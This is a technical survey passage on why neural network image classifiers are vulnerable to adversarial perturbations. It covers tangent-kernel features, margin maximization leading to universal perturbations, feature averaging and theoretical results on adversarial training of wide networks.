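Early in training, gradient descent amplifies the two directions about equally, and the factor of 19 appears only when the fit is nearly complete. Early stopping therefore keeps most of the robust part and leaves out much of the steep part. It doesn't help when the fit has only a steep part, as when the labels are 1 and $-1$. Stopping early then makes the output smaller but doesn't move the decision boundary.

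### What the features of real images look like

Tsilivis and Kempe computed these features for the ten MNIST digits and for the cars and airplanes in CIFAR-10. They used exact formulas for the infinite-width kernels of fully connected networks at five depths and convolutional networks at two. The CIFAR-10 kernels covered all 10,000 training images in the two classes.

They scored a feature's usefulness as its accuracy on held-out images when used alone as a classifier. For robustness, they measured the accuracy again after attacking the feature itself with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel once by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Accuracies are easier to use with more than two classes than the correlations used by Ilyas and colleagues. A feature counts as robust if its accuracy under attack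 is clearly above zero. This is a low standard, and a stronger attack with many steps might defeat some features that withstand a single step.

Among the first 100 features, those with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many others were useful but lost nearly all their accuracy under attack. Tsilivis and Kempe show useful, non-robust features from both earlier and later in the spectrum, so a fairly large eigenvalue does not guarantee robustness.

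A feature's input gradient, plotted as an image, shows what the feature responds to. For a picture of a car, the fourth feature seemed to represent the dominant colour and the fifth the horizontal edges. The gradients of the useful, non-robust features looked like random noise. The loss gradient of the whole model also changed from a coherent image to noise during training, as one would expect if the model learns the recognizable features first.

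The leading features looked very similar for all seven kernels, and the plots of usefulness against robustness hardly differed between architectures for the same dataset. The comparison was only visual, but it suggests that depth has little influence on which features of a lazily trained network are robust. This is consistent with the result that fully connected ReLU kernels of every depth have the same function space. Switching between LeCun and He initialization only rescales the kernel, so it leaves the features unchanged but changes how fast the network learns them.

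The MNIST scores should be read on a different scale from the CIFAR-10 scores. With ten classes, $v_i^{\top}Y$ is a list of ten numbers, and every output of $f^{(i)}$ is a multiple of that list. The largest number in the output always belongs to one of two classes, depending on the sign of the multiple, so a single feature can be right on at most about 20% of the digits. A feature counts as useful if its accuracy exceeds the 10% expected from guessing.

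### Does a large eigenvalue guarantee robustness?

Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, offer a proof of the pattern that Tsilivis and Kempe observed. They show that a perturbation $\delta$ of bounded size changes $f^{(i)}$ by at most the order of $1/\lambda_i$. To first order, the change is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\;\delta^{\top}\nabla_xK(x,X)\,v_i\,(v_i^{\top}Y).$$

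The proof assumes that the kernel's gradient is Lipschitz in $x$, which bounds the higher-order terms. It also treats everything after $1/\lambda_i$ as a constant.

Both assumptions limit what the result establishes. The gradient of a ReLU tangent kernel jumps at the training inputs, so the smoothness condition fails there. The remaining factor also varies from one eigenvector to the next. For a linear kernel it is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, so the change is at most of order $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. A standard inequality for kernel functions extends this to every kernel without any smoothness condition:

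$$|f^{(i)}(x+\delta)-f^{(i)}(x)|\le\frac{|v_i^{\top}Y|}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}\;D(x,x+\delta),$$

where $D(x,x')=\sqrt{K(x,x)+K(x',x')-2K(x,x')}$ is the distance between two inputs as measured by the kernel.

These upper limits guarantee that a feature with a large enough eigenvalue changes little, but they do not prove that a feature with a small eigenvalue changes a lot, or that a feature with a larger eigenvalue is always more robust. Singh and colleagues checked their bound on a linear network with 100 inputs and 1,000 Gaussian training examples. Features with larger eigenvalues changed less under perturbations of size 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. However, a linear network is the easiest case, because the exact slope formula applies to it.

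A stable feature may also be useless. Suppose the training images differ mostly in overall brightness, which is unrelated to the label. The brightness feature then has a large eigenvalue, and small perturbations barely affect it, but it does not help to tell cars from airplanes. Singh and colleagues account for this in a second result, for models of the form $\beta^{\top}\Phi(x)$ with fixed features $\Phi$. Gradient descent again learns the directions $u$ with large eigenvalues $\lambda$ first, but these are robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues only if they align with the true weights $\beta$. Their score for a direction is $\lambda\,(\beta^{\top}u)^2$, which is small if either the eigenvalue or the alignment is small.

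### Can one keep only the robust features?

To test whether removing non-robust features makes a classifier robust, Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the features by their accuracy under attack and built kernel models from the most robust ones, gradually adding more. For cars and airplanes, this gave some robustness, and an intermediate number of features worked best. For the ten digits, they could not reach a reasonable accuracy without losing robustness. They concluded that the robust features of an ordinary model are probably not enough to make a robust classifier, and that some change to the training data, such as adversarial training, seems necessary.

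A sum of features can be less robust than each feature alone. Suppose one feature outputs 1 and another $-0.9$ on some image, and a single perturbation can lower both by 0.1. Neither feature changes sign, but the sum falls from 0.1 to $-0.1$. A ranking that scores each feature separately does not account for this.

This result is consistent with another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which ordinary training on a set restricted to robust features produced a fairly robust network, because adversarial training had already found those features. To build the set, they started from an unrelated image for each training image and adjusted it until it produced the same activations as the training image in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network.

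The robustness gained this way is also limited to small attacks. When Singh and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on this dataset, it classified 79% of unmodified images correctly, but only 9.6% under $\ell_2$ attacks of length 0.5 and 1.3% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 8/255. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 55% and 42%.

Singh and colleagues also tried removing features from networks after training, keeping only the highest-scoring directions in the last hidden layer. These directions come from an eigenvalue decomposition similar to the tangent kernel's, but they are not tangent-kernel features. For an ordinary ResNet-18, accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack rose from 1.0% to 4.4%, while accuracy on unmodified images fell from 95% to 89%. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18, accuracy under attack rose from 42.2% to 43.3%. These small gains also suggest that selecting among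 existing features cannot replace learning better ones.

### Attacks computed before training

The features of the kernel are relevant to actual networks only if the two share the same weaknesses. Tsilivis and Kempe tested this by attacking trained networks with perturbations computed from the kernel alone. For two classes, the one-step attack within an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\epsilon$ is

$$\tilde x=x-\epsilon\,y\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla f_t(x)\big),$$

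where $f_t$ is the kernel's prediction after training time $t$. Computing it requires the architecture and the training data, but not the trained weights, so an attacker could prepare it before training starts.

The targets were two-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 or 10,000 units, trained on all of MNIST or on the CIFAR-10 cars and airplanes. Only the first layer was trained, using the squared loss and a small learning rate for 100,000 steps. Throughout training, the networks' loss gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as the kernel's. Attacks computed from the kernel reduced accuracy about as much as attacks computed from the networks' own weights, and both eventually reduced it to zero. Networks with different random seeds had almost identical gradients, which helps explain why adversarial examples for one network often fool another.

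In these networks, the architecture and the training data determine most of the vulnerability, and the random starting weights contribute little. This depends on the small initialization. The starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, which gives the untrained network a slope of about 0.4 on CIFAR-10 images. With a standard deviation of 1, the slope would be about 39. Tsilivis and Kempe also subtracted the network's starting output before comparing gradients. A large random start would add a slope that the kernel attack cannot account for, because it differs from one draw to the next. Adversarial examples that exploit this slope would be bugs in the sense above, since they come from a particular set of weights, not from a pattern in the data.

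The agreement also depends on the kernel staying fixed during training. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the kernel changes substantially in ordinary convolutional networks, and even more under adversarial training. Its eigenvectors at initialization then no longer describe the trained network's features, and a network that learns new features might replace steep ones with more robust features.

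## What changes when the weights move far from their starting values?

Moving far from the starting weights does not by itself make a network robust. It can remove the random slope that keeps lazily trained networks vulnerable, but ordinary training then tends to produce two-layer ReLU networks that are sensitive to many features of the data at once, so a small perturbation that shifts them all together changes the predicted label. Much more robust networks exist for the same data, but widening the network does not make training reach them.

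### Why small starting weights force a large movement

A network with very small weights has outputs near zero, so its weights must grow a great deal before it can fit labels of ordinary size. Zhu and colleagues turn this into a condition for leaving the lazy regime. Their Theorem 2 covers ReLU networks of depth $L$ with one output and inputs of length 1, where layer $l$ starts with weights of standard deviation $\beta_l$. If the width $m$ is much larger than $d$ and

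$$\Big(m^{3/2}\sum_{l=1}^L\beta_l\Big)^L\ll1,$$

then with high probability the weights of every layer at some time move by many times their starting size:

$$\sup_t\frac{\|W_l(t)-W_l(0)\|_F}{\|W_l(0)\|_F}\gg1.$$

Setting every $\beta_l$ to $1/m^2$ turns the left side of the condition into $(L/\sqrt m)^L$, which is small when $m$ is much larger than $L^2$.

The proof relies on the fact that the ReLU never lengthens a vector, so the output is at most the product of the layers' norms. Once the network outputs at least 1/4 on some training example, that product must be at least 1/4. Continuous-time gradient descent also adds the same amount to every layer's squared norm, so no layer can stay small while the others grow.

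In a two-layer network for MNIST with $d=784$ and 1,024 units, setting $\beta=1/m^2$, about one millionth, gives the two layers starting norms of 0.00085 and 0.00003. Both norms have to reach about 0.5, so they grow by factors of roughly 600 and 16,000. Under He initialization, they would start at 45 and 1.4.

The theorem assumes that training reaches a low loss, which isn't guaranteed from such a start. At depth 10 and the same width, the starting output would be about $10^{-48}$, too small to store in single precision. The example with $1/m^2$ is therefore practical only for shallow networks.

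### Is a small gradient a sign of robustness?

Theorem 3 of Zhu and colleagues bounds perturbation stability early in the training of such networks. It covers two-layer networks trained with squared loss on $n$ examples, with $\beta=m^{-c}$ in both layers, $c\ge1.5$ and $m$ much larger than $n^2$. Up to a constant,

$$\frac{\mathscr P(f_t,\epsilon)}{\epsilon}\lesssim\frac{\sqrt{n\log m}+n}{m^{c-1}}\left(\frac1{\sqrt{n^3m}}+\frac1{m^{c-0.5}}\right).$$

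The bound falls as the width grows, and falls faster for smaller starting weights. For a fixed number of examples, it scales roughly as $m^{-1.5}$ when $c=2$ and $m^{-2.5}$ when $c=3$. Zhu and colleagues give $m^{-2.5}$ and $m^{-4.5}$, but these rates come from the smaller of the two terms in the brackets.

However, the same argument also implies that the output is close to zero. The proof bounds the gradient by $\sum_r|a_r|\,\|w_r\|$, where $w_r$ and $a_r$ are the incoming and outgoing weights of unit $r$. For inputs of length 1, this sum also bounds $|f(x)|$. With $n=10$, $m=1{,}000$, $c=2$ and all constants set to 1, the bound is 0.00002, so the output is far too small to fit labels of $\pm1$.

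The bound cannot hold once the network has fitted its training labels, because an output of 1 on an input of length 1 requires a gradient of length at least 1. Before training, the output and the gradient shrink together as the width grows, so the predicted labels become no harder to change.

The proof also fails as written. It requires each output weight to move by at most

$$R_a=\frac1n\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_0}{8nm}}-\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\beta,$$

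where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix, and it treats $\lambda_0$ as if it did not depend on $\beta$. But the diagonal entries of this matrix are $m\beta^2/2$, so $\lambda_0$ cannot be larger than that. Substituting this value gives $R_a\le\big(\tfrac1{4n^{3/2}}-0.8\big)\beta$, which is negative for every $n$. No movement can satisfy a negative limit.

In their MNIST experiments, Zhu and colleagues started the two-layer networks outside the lazy regime at $\beta=1/m^2$. The weights of these networks moved much further, relative to their starting size, than those under He initialization. Their perturbation stability was far lower and fell steadily with width instead of first rising. Even smaller starting weights gave the same trend, though the differences between initializations were smaller than the theorem suggests.

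A delay in training could produce the same trend. While the outputs are near zero, the training errors hardly change, so each unit grows independently of the others, at a rate that doesn't depend on the width. The output after a given time is then proportional to $m\beta^2=m^{-3}$, and doubling the width divides both the output and the gradient by eight. The time needed to reach outputs of order 1 grows as $\ln m$, so it is 3.5 times longer for 16,384 units than for 16, but all the networks trained for the same 50 passes through the data.

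Zhu and colleagues do not report accuracy for the two-layer MNIST networks. Their much deeper convolutional network, ResNet-110, reached 92.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the small initialization and 92.9% with He initialization. A small initialization therefore does not necessarily prevent learning, but this result does not show how far the MNIST networks had trained.

### Where ordinary training ends

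The logistic and exponential losses, the standard losses for two-class classification, never reach zero, so once a network labels all its training examples correctly, training keeps lowering the loss by making the weights larger. Multiplying all weights and biases of a two-layer ReLU network by the same positive number does not change its labels, so robustness depends only on the direction of the weight vector $\theta$.

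Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, identified the directions in which training can end. Their theorem states that continuous-time gradient descent converges in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions (the KKT conditions) of

$$\min_\theta\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if(x_i;\theta)\ge1\ \text{ for every }i.$$

This process, known as margin maximization, favours small weights among all networks whose output has the correct sign and a size of at least 1 on every training example. It need not end at the best solution, or even a local optimum. The theorem holds for any width and any starting weights, as long as the loss at some point becomes small enough that the network classifies every training example correctly.

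For a linear classifier, a larger margin means a larger distance to the decision boundary. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, show that in a ReLU network it can mean the opposite. Their example has $d$ training inputs $x_i=\sqrt d\,e_i$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in coordinate $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Half the labels are 1 and half are $-1$. Two networks, each with one unit per input and output weights equal to the labels, both fit these data exactly:

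- In the robust network, unit $j$ computes $\phi(2x_j\cdot x/d-1)$. Each training input opens only its own unit and is $\sqrt d/2$ away from opening any other. A perturbation shorter than $\sqrt d/2$ cannot change its label.
- In the other network, unit $j$ computes $\phi(x_j\cdot x/d)$. Without the bias, each training input lies exactly at the switching point of every other unit. Adding $4/d$ times the sum of all inputs labelled $-1$ to an input labelled 1 opens $d/2$ negative units at once. Each contributes $-4/d$, so the output falls from 1 to $-1$.

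This perturbation has length $2\sqrt2\approx2.8$ for every input dimension $d$. When $d=784$, the inputs have length 28, and the robust network tolerates any perturbation shorter than 14.

Margin maximization favours the fragile network because its weights are smaller. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. When these factors are chosen to minimize the squared norm of all weights, that norm at $d=784$ is about 1,570 for the robust network and 56 for the fragile one. The fragile network's units can also be merged into two, one for the sum of all inputs labelled 1 and another for the sum of those labelled $-1$. The merged network still fits the data, and its squared norm is 2.8. Its decision boundary is at distance 1 from every training input, compared with about 1.4 before merging.

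### Why the trained network has a universal perturbation

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues extends this example to $n$ training inputs of length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly orthogonal. If $p$ is the largest inner product between two of them (in absolute value), $n$ may be at most $(d+1)/(3(p+1))$. When each class has at least a fixed share of the examples, a single vector

$$z=\eta\sum_iy_ix_i,\qquad\|z\|=O\big(\sqrt{d/n}\big),$$

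flips the label of every training example: subtracting $z$ from the inputs labelled 1 and adding it to the others is enough. The proof takes four steps.

1. The optimality conditions make each unit's incoming weights a combination of the training inputs,
$$w_j=v_j\sum_i\lambda_iy_is_{ij}x_i,\qquad\lambda_i\ge0,$$
where $v_j$ is the output weight and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if input $i$ opens unit $j$ and 0 if it does not. The random starting weights no longer appear.

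2. Every training example has an output of exactly $1$ or $-1$. An example with a larger output would have $\lambda_i=0$, and the other, nearly orthogonal inputs could not produce that output on their own.

3. Subtracting $z$ from an input labelled 1 does not raise the sum in any unit with a positive output weight, because the inputs in $w_j$ barely overlap with one another.

4. The same step raises the sums in the units with negative output weights. A short first part of the step opens any that were closed, and the rest raises their total output by at least 2. These units respond strongly enough because they have to produce $-1$ on the examples with that label.

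The output therefore falls from 1 to $-1$ or below. All $n$ inputs contribute to the change, so $\eta$ only has to be about $1/n$. The sum $\sum_iy_ix_i$ has a length of about $\sqrt{nd}$, so the length of $z$ is about $\sqrt{d/n}$.

When $n$ is close to $d$, the perturbation has a length of order 1, the same scale as for an untrained network with inputs of length $\sqrt d$, even though the trained network no longer has the random slope. Because $z$ depends only on the training set, the same $z$ causes misclassification in every two-layer network to which training might converge.

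Vardi and colleagues tested the theorem with up to 1,000 input dimensions and between $d^{0.5}$ and $d^{1.5}$ training examples, many more than the theorem allows. They trained until the loss was below $10^{-30}$. A single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ flipped the classification of every example whose margin was within 10% of the smallest, and these examples made up at least 92% of the training set. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units had almost no effect on how long the perturbation had to be.

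The labels in these experiments were random, so the networks could only fit noise. Wang and colleagues' networks did become robust when their weights could move further, but they were trained on attacked inputs, which changes what training minimizes.

### Can the same bias help accuracy and harm robustness?

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, prove a similar result for structured data and for test inputs. Their inputs form $k$ Gaussian clusters, each with a single label, whose centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal. With about $k$ training examples, up to logarithmic factors, a two-layer network of any width that reaches a small enough training loss converges to one with low test error. The extra parameters therefore cause no harmful overfitting.

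The same network is vulnerable to a perturbation along $\sum_j y_j\mu_j$, where $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$ and $y_j$ is its label. The perturbation's length is of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ when each label has a fixed share of the clusters. A network with one unit per cluster would also label new inputs correctly, but changing its labels would take a perturbation longer than $\sqrt{d}/8$. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is similarly robust when the clusters are tight.

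The linear classifier $x\mapsto w\cdot x$ with $w=\frac1d\sum_jy_j\mu_j$ shows why accuracy and fragility can go together. For an input at the centre of a cluster, only that cluster's term contributes to $w\cdot x$, so the output is the correct label, $1$ or $-1$. But the gradient is $w$, which combines all $k$ centres and has length $\sqrt{k/d}$, so an attacker can reach the decision boundary, at distance $\sqrt{d/k}$, by shifting the input a little along each centre. Frei and colleagues show that the trained ReLU network, though nonlinear, is also sensitive to all $k$ directions.

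"Non-robust" here means less robust than the data allow. For 100 tight clusters of 224 by 224 pixel colour images, $\sqrt{d/k}$ is 10% of the input's length, ignoring constants, while a network with one unit per cluster tolerates perturbations of about 50%. The corresponding distance for an untrained network is about 0.26%. On data with few clusters, a network that has learned features could therefore be much more robust than a lazy one but still much less robust than the best possible network.

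The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet at practical sizes. For $d=3{,}072$ and exactly orthogonal centres, they allow at most nine clusters, even if the centres have length 55 and the noise has a typical length of only 1. If the noise in each coordinate has variance 1, the assumptions cannot hold at that dimension for any number of clusters.

### How gradient descent comes to average features

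The theorems about margins describe the limit of training, which can take very long to approach. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead analyse gradient descent over a finite time on data with $k$ exactly orthogonal clusters. They start a two-layer ReLU network from small weights and train only its first layer. Each unit's weights approach an average of the cluster centres, to which each cluster contributes nearly equally. This proves a conjecture by Min and Vidal for this setting.

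The averaging network fails under perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, while the best possible network withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. Li and colleagues' proof that a network learns a fragile solution requires small starting weights, the same initialization that takes the network out of the lazy regime.

More detailed labels can prevent the averaging. Li and colleagues prove that a network trained to identify each input's cluster, instead of only its class, learns the individual centres. Combining its outputs into two classes then gives a classifier with the best possible robustness, up to a constant. For example, a network that has to tell even digits from odd ones could train on all ten digit labels. In experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, they also found averaging, and finer labels improved robustness. This remedy requires someone to know and label the features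 in advance.

Min and Vidal found in 2024 that the outcome also depends on the activation function, and that a polynomial version of the ReLU leads to robust networks on clustered data. Comparing weight norms shows why this is plausible. Suppose a unit computes

$$v\,\frac{\phi(w\cdot x)^q}{\|w\|^{q-1}},$$

which is the ordinary ReLU for $q=1$. If a class has $K$ orthogonal clusters, an averaging unit has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt K$ with each centre, and the power $q$ reduces its response to $K^{-q/2}$. To compensate, its weights need a squared norm proportional to $K^{q/2}$. Using a separate unit for each cluster costs $K$ in the same units. With ten clusters per class, averaging costs 3.2 and separate units cost 10 for the ReLU, but for $q=3$ averaging costs 32 and separate units still cost 10. Small weights then favour the robust network.

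### Directions in which the data do not vary

Small starting weights help against one kind of attack. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi studied data that lie in a low-dimensional subspace, such as images whose border pixels are always black. The loss gradient for a unit's incoming weights is a linear combination of the training inputs, so training never changes the part of those weights perpendicular to the subspace. An attacker can use the random slope that the network's output keeps in those perpendicular directions.

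The initialization determines how easily perturbations in dimensions where the training data doesn't vary can change the trained network's output. Suppose MNIST images, scaled to length 1, varied in only 100 of their 784 dimensions. Under NTK initialization, the untrained network's slope in the other 684 dimensions is about 26. If the output weights and which units were active stayed roughly the same during training, a perturbation of length 0.04 in those dimensions could reduce a fitted output of 1 to 0. Under He initialization, the slope is 20 times smaller and would do little harm.

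Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, also helps. With decay rate $\lambda$, the leftover part shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, because no training signal restores it. Without decay, this part becomes negligible only once the other weights have grown much larger, which Haldar and colleagues expect at convergence. That can take a very long time. Li and colleagues note that the distance to the limiting direction may shrink only as $1/\ln t$, so halving it would require squaring the training time.

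*Guiding Two-Layer Neural Network Lipschitzness via Gradient Descent Learning Rate Constraints* (Sung, Kratsios and Forman, 2025) bounds the Lipschitz constant of a two-layer network throughout training when the learning rate eventually decays exponentially, which slows the weights down. But the bound grows in proportion to the width and does not account for the size of the output. In the paper's small experiments, networks trained with a constant learning rate were about as smooth as those trained with a decaying one.

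Smaller starting weights and weight decay reduce only the slope that remains outside the data's subspace after training. The perturbation of Vardi and colleagues is a combination of the training inputs, so it lies inside that subspace, and neither method protects against it.

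## What does theory predict when wide or deep networks are trained adversarially?

A wide enough network can fit attacked training examples while its weights stay near their starting values, and adversarial training finds such a fit. This guarantee does not extend to new inputs. Kernel theory predicts that a network trained for too long loses robustness, although two versions of the theory predict different end points for training. Depth makes adversarial training harder unless the network is also wide or has shortcut connections. For one kind of data, a network that learns features provably becomes more robust than its tangent kernel can be.

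### Can a wide network fit attacked examples?

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that adversarial training does nearly as well as the best network close to the starting weights. They train the $H$ matrices between the hidden layers of a ReLU network of width $m$. After each step, they move any matrix further than $R/\sqrt m$ from its start back to that distance. At some step, the loss on the attacked examples comes within $\epsilon$ of the smallest worst-case loss of any network in this region. The proof requires $m$ to be at least of order $R^9H^{16}/\epsilon^7$ and $d^2$.

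The proof treats training as a repeated game. In each round, the attack perturbs the inputs and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on them. While the weights are near their initial values, the network is almost linear in them, so the loss is almost convex. A standard result on online learning then shows that the network's average loss over all rounds is at most slightly above that of the best fixed weights on the same perturbed inputs. The loss of those fixed weights on these inputs is at most their worst-case loss.

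The argument works for any attack, even a weak one, but the bound covers only the attack used in training. Training on weak attacks therefore guarantees robustness only to weak attacks. The required width is also far from practical. With four trained matrices, $R=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and all constants set to 1, it is about $4\times10^{16}$ units, and doubling the depth multiplies it by 65,536. Gao and colleagues note that adding depth can only worsen their bound.

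The remaining step is to show that the region contains a robust network. For two layers and a smooth nonlinearity, Gao and colleagues assume that the tangent kernel's function space contains a function with nearly the right value at every allowed perturbation of every training input. A width of order $R^4/\epsilon^2$ then suffices, but $R$ can be very large. For a squared ReLU, the width they require grows as $(1/\epsilon)^{\Omega(d)}$, exponentially in the input dimension $d$.

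Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed this exponential dependence on $d$ for ordinary two-layer ReLU networks. They assume that the training inputs have length 1 and lie at least $\delta$ apart, and that the attack radius $\rho$ is below $\delta/2$. With $\gamma=\delta(\delta-2\rho)$, a width polynomial in $d$ and $(n/\epsilon)^{1/\gamma}$ is enough for $n$ examples. Their proof constructs the function

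$$f^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,q(x_i\cdot x),$$

where $q$ is a polynomial close to 1 when $x$ is within $\rho$ of $x_i$ and close to 0 when $x$ is further than $\delta-\rho$ away. The sum therefore returns nearly the right label throughout the ball around each training input. A wide ReLU network can approximate $f^*$ without moving far from its start.

The exponent in this polynomial width is large. The bound on the coefficients of $q$ is about $(48n/\epsilon)^{100/\gamma}$. For 50,000 random inputs, $\rho=0.05$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, $\gamma$ is about 1.4 and the bound is about $10^{535}$. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the width stays exponential in $1/\gamma$ even as the attack radius tends to zero, whereas the width in the theory of ordinary training is not exponential in $1/\gamma$.

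The function $f^*$ only memorizes the training data, since its output is close to zero at any input further than $\delta-\rho$ from every training input. Training may find a different function, but neither paper proves anything about robustness at new inputs.

| Result | Network | Attack | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, deep | ReLU, weights held near the start | any within the allowed set | comparison with the best network nearby |
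| Gao and colleagues, two layers | smooth nonlinearity | any within the allowed set | the kernel can fit the data robustly |
| Zhang and colleagues | two-layer ReLU | any within radius $\rho$ | inputs at least $\delta>2\rho$ apart |

Gao and colleagues also ask how large a model must be to fit attacked examples. They use the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. A class that can fit any labels on any $n$ well-separated inputs in $d$ dimensions, and keep each label throughout a ball around its input, must have a VC dimension of at least order $nd$. Fitting only the inputs requires a VC dimension of at most order $n\log n$. They conclude that robustness requires width. However, the VC dimension of a ReLU network grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of layers, so this bound alone does not favour width over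 depth.

### How can a lazy network be robust on its training set?

Wang and colleagues proved that lazily trained two-layer networks still have adversarial examples at a distance of order $1/\sqrt d$. These results seem to contradict that theorem because they make a different assumption about how far the weights may move relative to the random starting function.

If we rescale the networks of Zhang and colleagues so that their starting weights have variance 1, each unit may move by up to $R/m^{1/6}$, while the vulnerability theorem allows only $C_0/\sqrt m$. With a million units, these limits are $R/10$ and $C_0/1{,}000$. Zhang and colleagues also choose small output weights, so the starting function and its slope shrink as $m^{-1/3}$ and have little effect on the trained network.

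Gao and colleagues use mirror initialization for their two-layer networks, so these networks start with no random slope. Their $R$ may also grow with the dimension, whereas the vulnerability theorem keeps $C_0$ fixed.

Both kinds of network still stay close to their linearization, so the vulnerability theorem does not rule out robustness for every linearized network.

### Why might long training undo robustness?

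Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, used the tangent kernel to explain robust overfitting. Because an attack confined to a ball is hard to analyse in continuous time, they let the input follow the loss gradient for a fixed time $S$, at a rate $c_i(t)$ they can set separately for each training example.

The calculation is simplest with one output and squared loss. Let $e_i$ be the error on the unattacked example $x_i$, and let $g_i$ be the length of the input gradient there, which the theory holds at its starting value. During the attack, the error grows at a rate proportional to itself, so it ends up multiplied by

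$$q_i(t)=\exp\big(c_i(t)\,g_i^2\,S\big).$$

The training equation becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}f_t(x)=-\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,q_i(t)\,e_i(t).$$

This is ordinary kernel training, except that the error on example $i$ counts $q_i$ times. Averaged over random starts, the solution for an infinitely wide network is

$$f_t(x)=K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\Big(I-e^{-K(X,X)\,\Xi(t)}\Big)Y,$$

where $\Xi(t)$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $\int_0^tq_i(\tau)\,d\tau$. As these entries grow, the exponential vanishes and the network approaches the minimum-norm interpolant, which is also where ordinary training ends. Fu and Wang call this "AT degeneration" and consider it the main cause of robust overfitting. Early stopping helps, in their view, because it preserves the effect of $\Xi(t)$.

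The exponential formula is exact only if the ratios between the $q_i$ stay constant during training. Otherwise the matrices $K(X,X)\operatorname{diag}(q_i(t))$ at different times do not commute, and the solution is more complicated. The end point is the same either way, because in the linearized model the change in output at any $x$ equals $K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}$ times the change at the training inputs. Only one function is therefore possible once all training errors are zero.

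If all the $q_i$ are equal, adversarial training in this model follows the same path as ordinary training, only faster. In the earlier example with two training inputs, ordinary training needed 10 time units to learn 63% of the steep direction, while adversarial training with $q_i=3$ needs 3.3. In an infinitely wide fully connected network, $g_i$ depends only on the length of the input. For inputs of equal length, any benefit of adversarial training beyond that of early stopping must therefore come from attacking some examples harder than others.

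### Does the attack fade as the network fits its data?

The end point of training depends on how Fu and Wang model the attack. They make its strength proportional to the training error, so for bounded rates $c_i$ the attack fades as the network fits the labels. An attack with a fixed radius would still produce a large loss near any training input where the network's output is correct but changes steeply.

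They prove that the model describes real wide networks in the limit where the input dimension grows along with the widths while the training set stays fixed. In this limit, an attack of bounded length becomes a vanishing fraction of the input's length, so the tangent kernel barely changes between an input and its attacked version. For comparison, an attack that changes every pixel by 8/255 has about 6% of the length of an image with a root-mean-square brightness of one half. The theorem also requires a smooth nonlinearity and covers only a fixed training time, whereas degeneration concerns the limit of long training.

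Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, keep the attack radius $\epsilon$ fixed during training and add a penalty $\lambda$ times the squared norm of the function. To first order, the worst-case squared error at a training input is

$$\big(|y_i-f(x_i)|+\epsilon\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|\big)^2.$$

If $\lambda$ is much smaller than $\epsilon^2$, the best function fits every label and is flat at every training input, so it has to be steeper in between. For example, if the labels are 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$, a straight line fits them with slope 1. The cubic $3x^2-2x^3$, which fits them and is flat at both points, reaches a slope of 1.5 halfway between them.

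Zhang and Li show that, in several settings, adversarial training without a penalty gives a larger Lipschitz constant and a larger error on new data than ordinary kernel regression. With a suitable penalty, both are smaller than in ordinary regression. The analysis applies when the attack and the penalty are small. Zhang and Li report that experiments on artificial and real data agree with the analysis.

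Fu and Wang's theory predicts that the network converges to the ordinary interpolant, while Zhang and Li's predicts that training ends with a function that is flat at the training inputs and too steep elsewhere. Measuring the input gradients at training images late in adversarial training could distinguish the two.

### Training an infinitely wide network adversarially

Fu and Wang turned their formula into an algorithm, Adv-NTK. It replaces the diagonal of $\Xi(t)$ with free parameters, one for each training image and class, and fits them to minimize the squared error on separate validation images under a projected gradient descent attack. The kernel stays fixed.

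They tested it on 12,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 10,000 to build the kernel predictor and 2,000 for validation. The comparison included ordinary kernel regression and adversarially trained finite networks, which both used all 12,000 images. Accuracy on test images under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255 was:

| Network | Finite network, adversarial training | Ordinary kernel | Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
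| Fully connected, 3 layers | 26.9% | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 21.1% | 4.7% | 21.9% |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 12.6% | 1.3% | 26.8% |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | 10.0% | 3.5% | 13.1% |

Weighting the examples differently can therefore make a fixed kernel much more robust. For fully connected networks, going from 3 to 10 layers lowered Adv-NTK's accuracy under attacks of size 8/255 but raised it from 27.4% to 30.9% at 4/255. The same change raised the ordinary kernel's accuracy at 4/255 from 9.9% to 24.4%.

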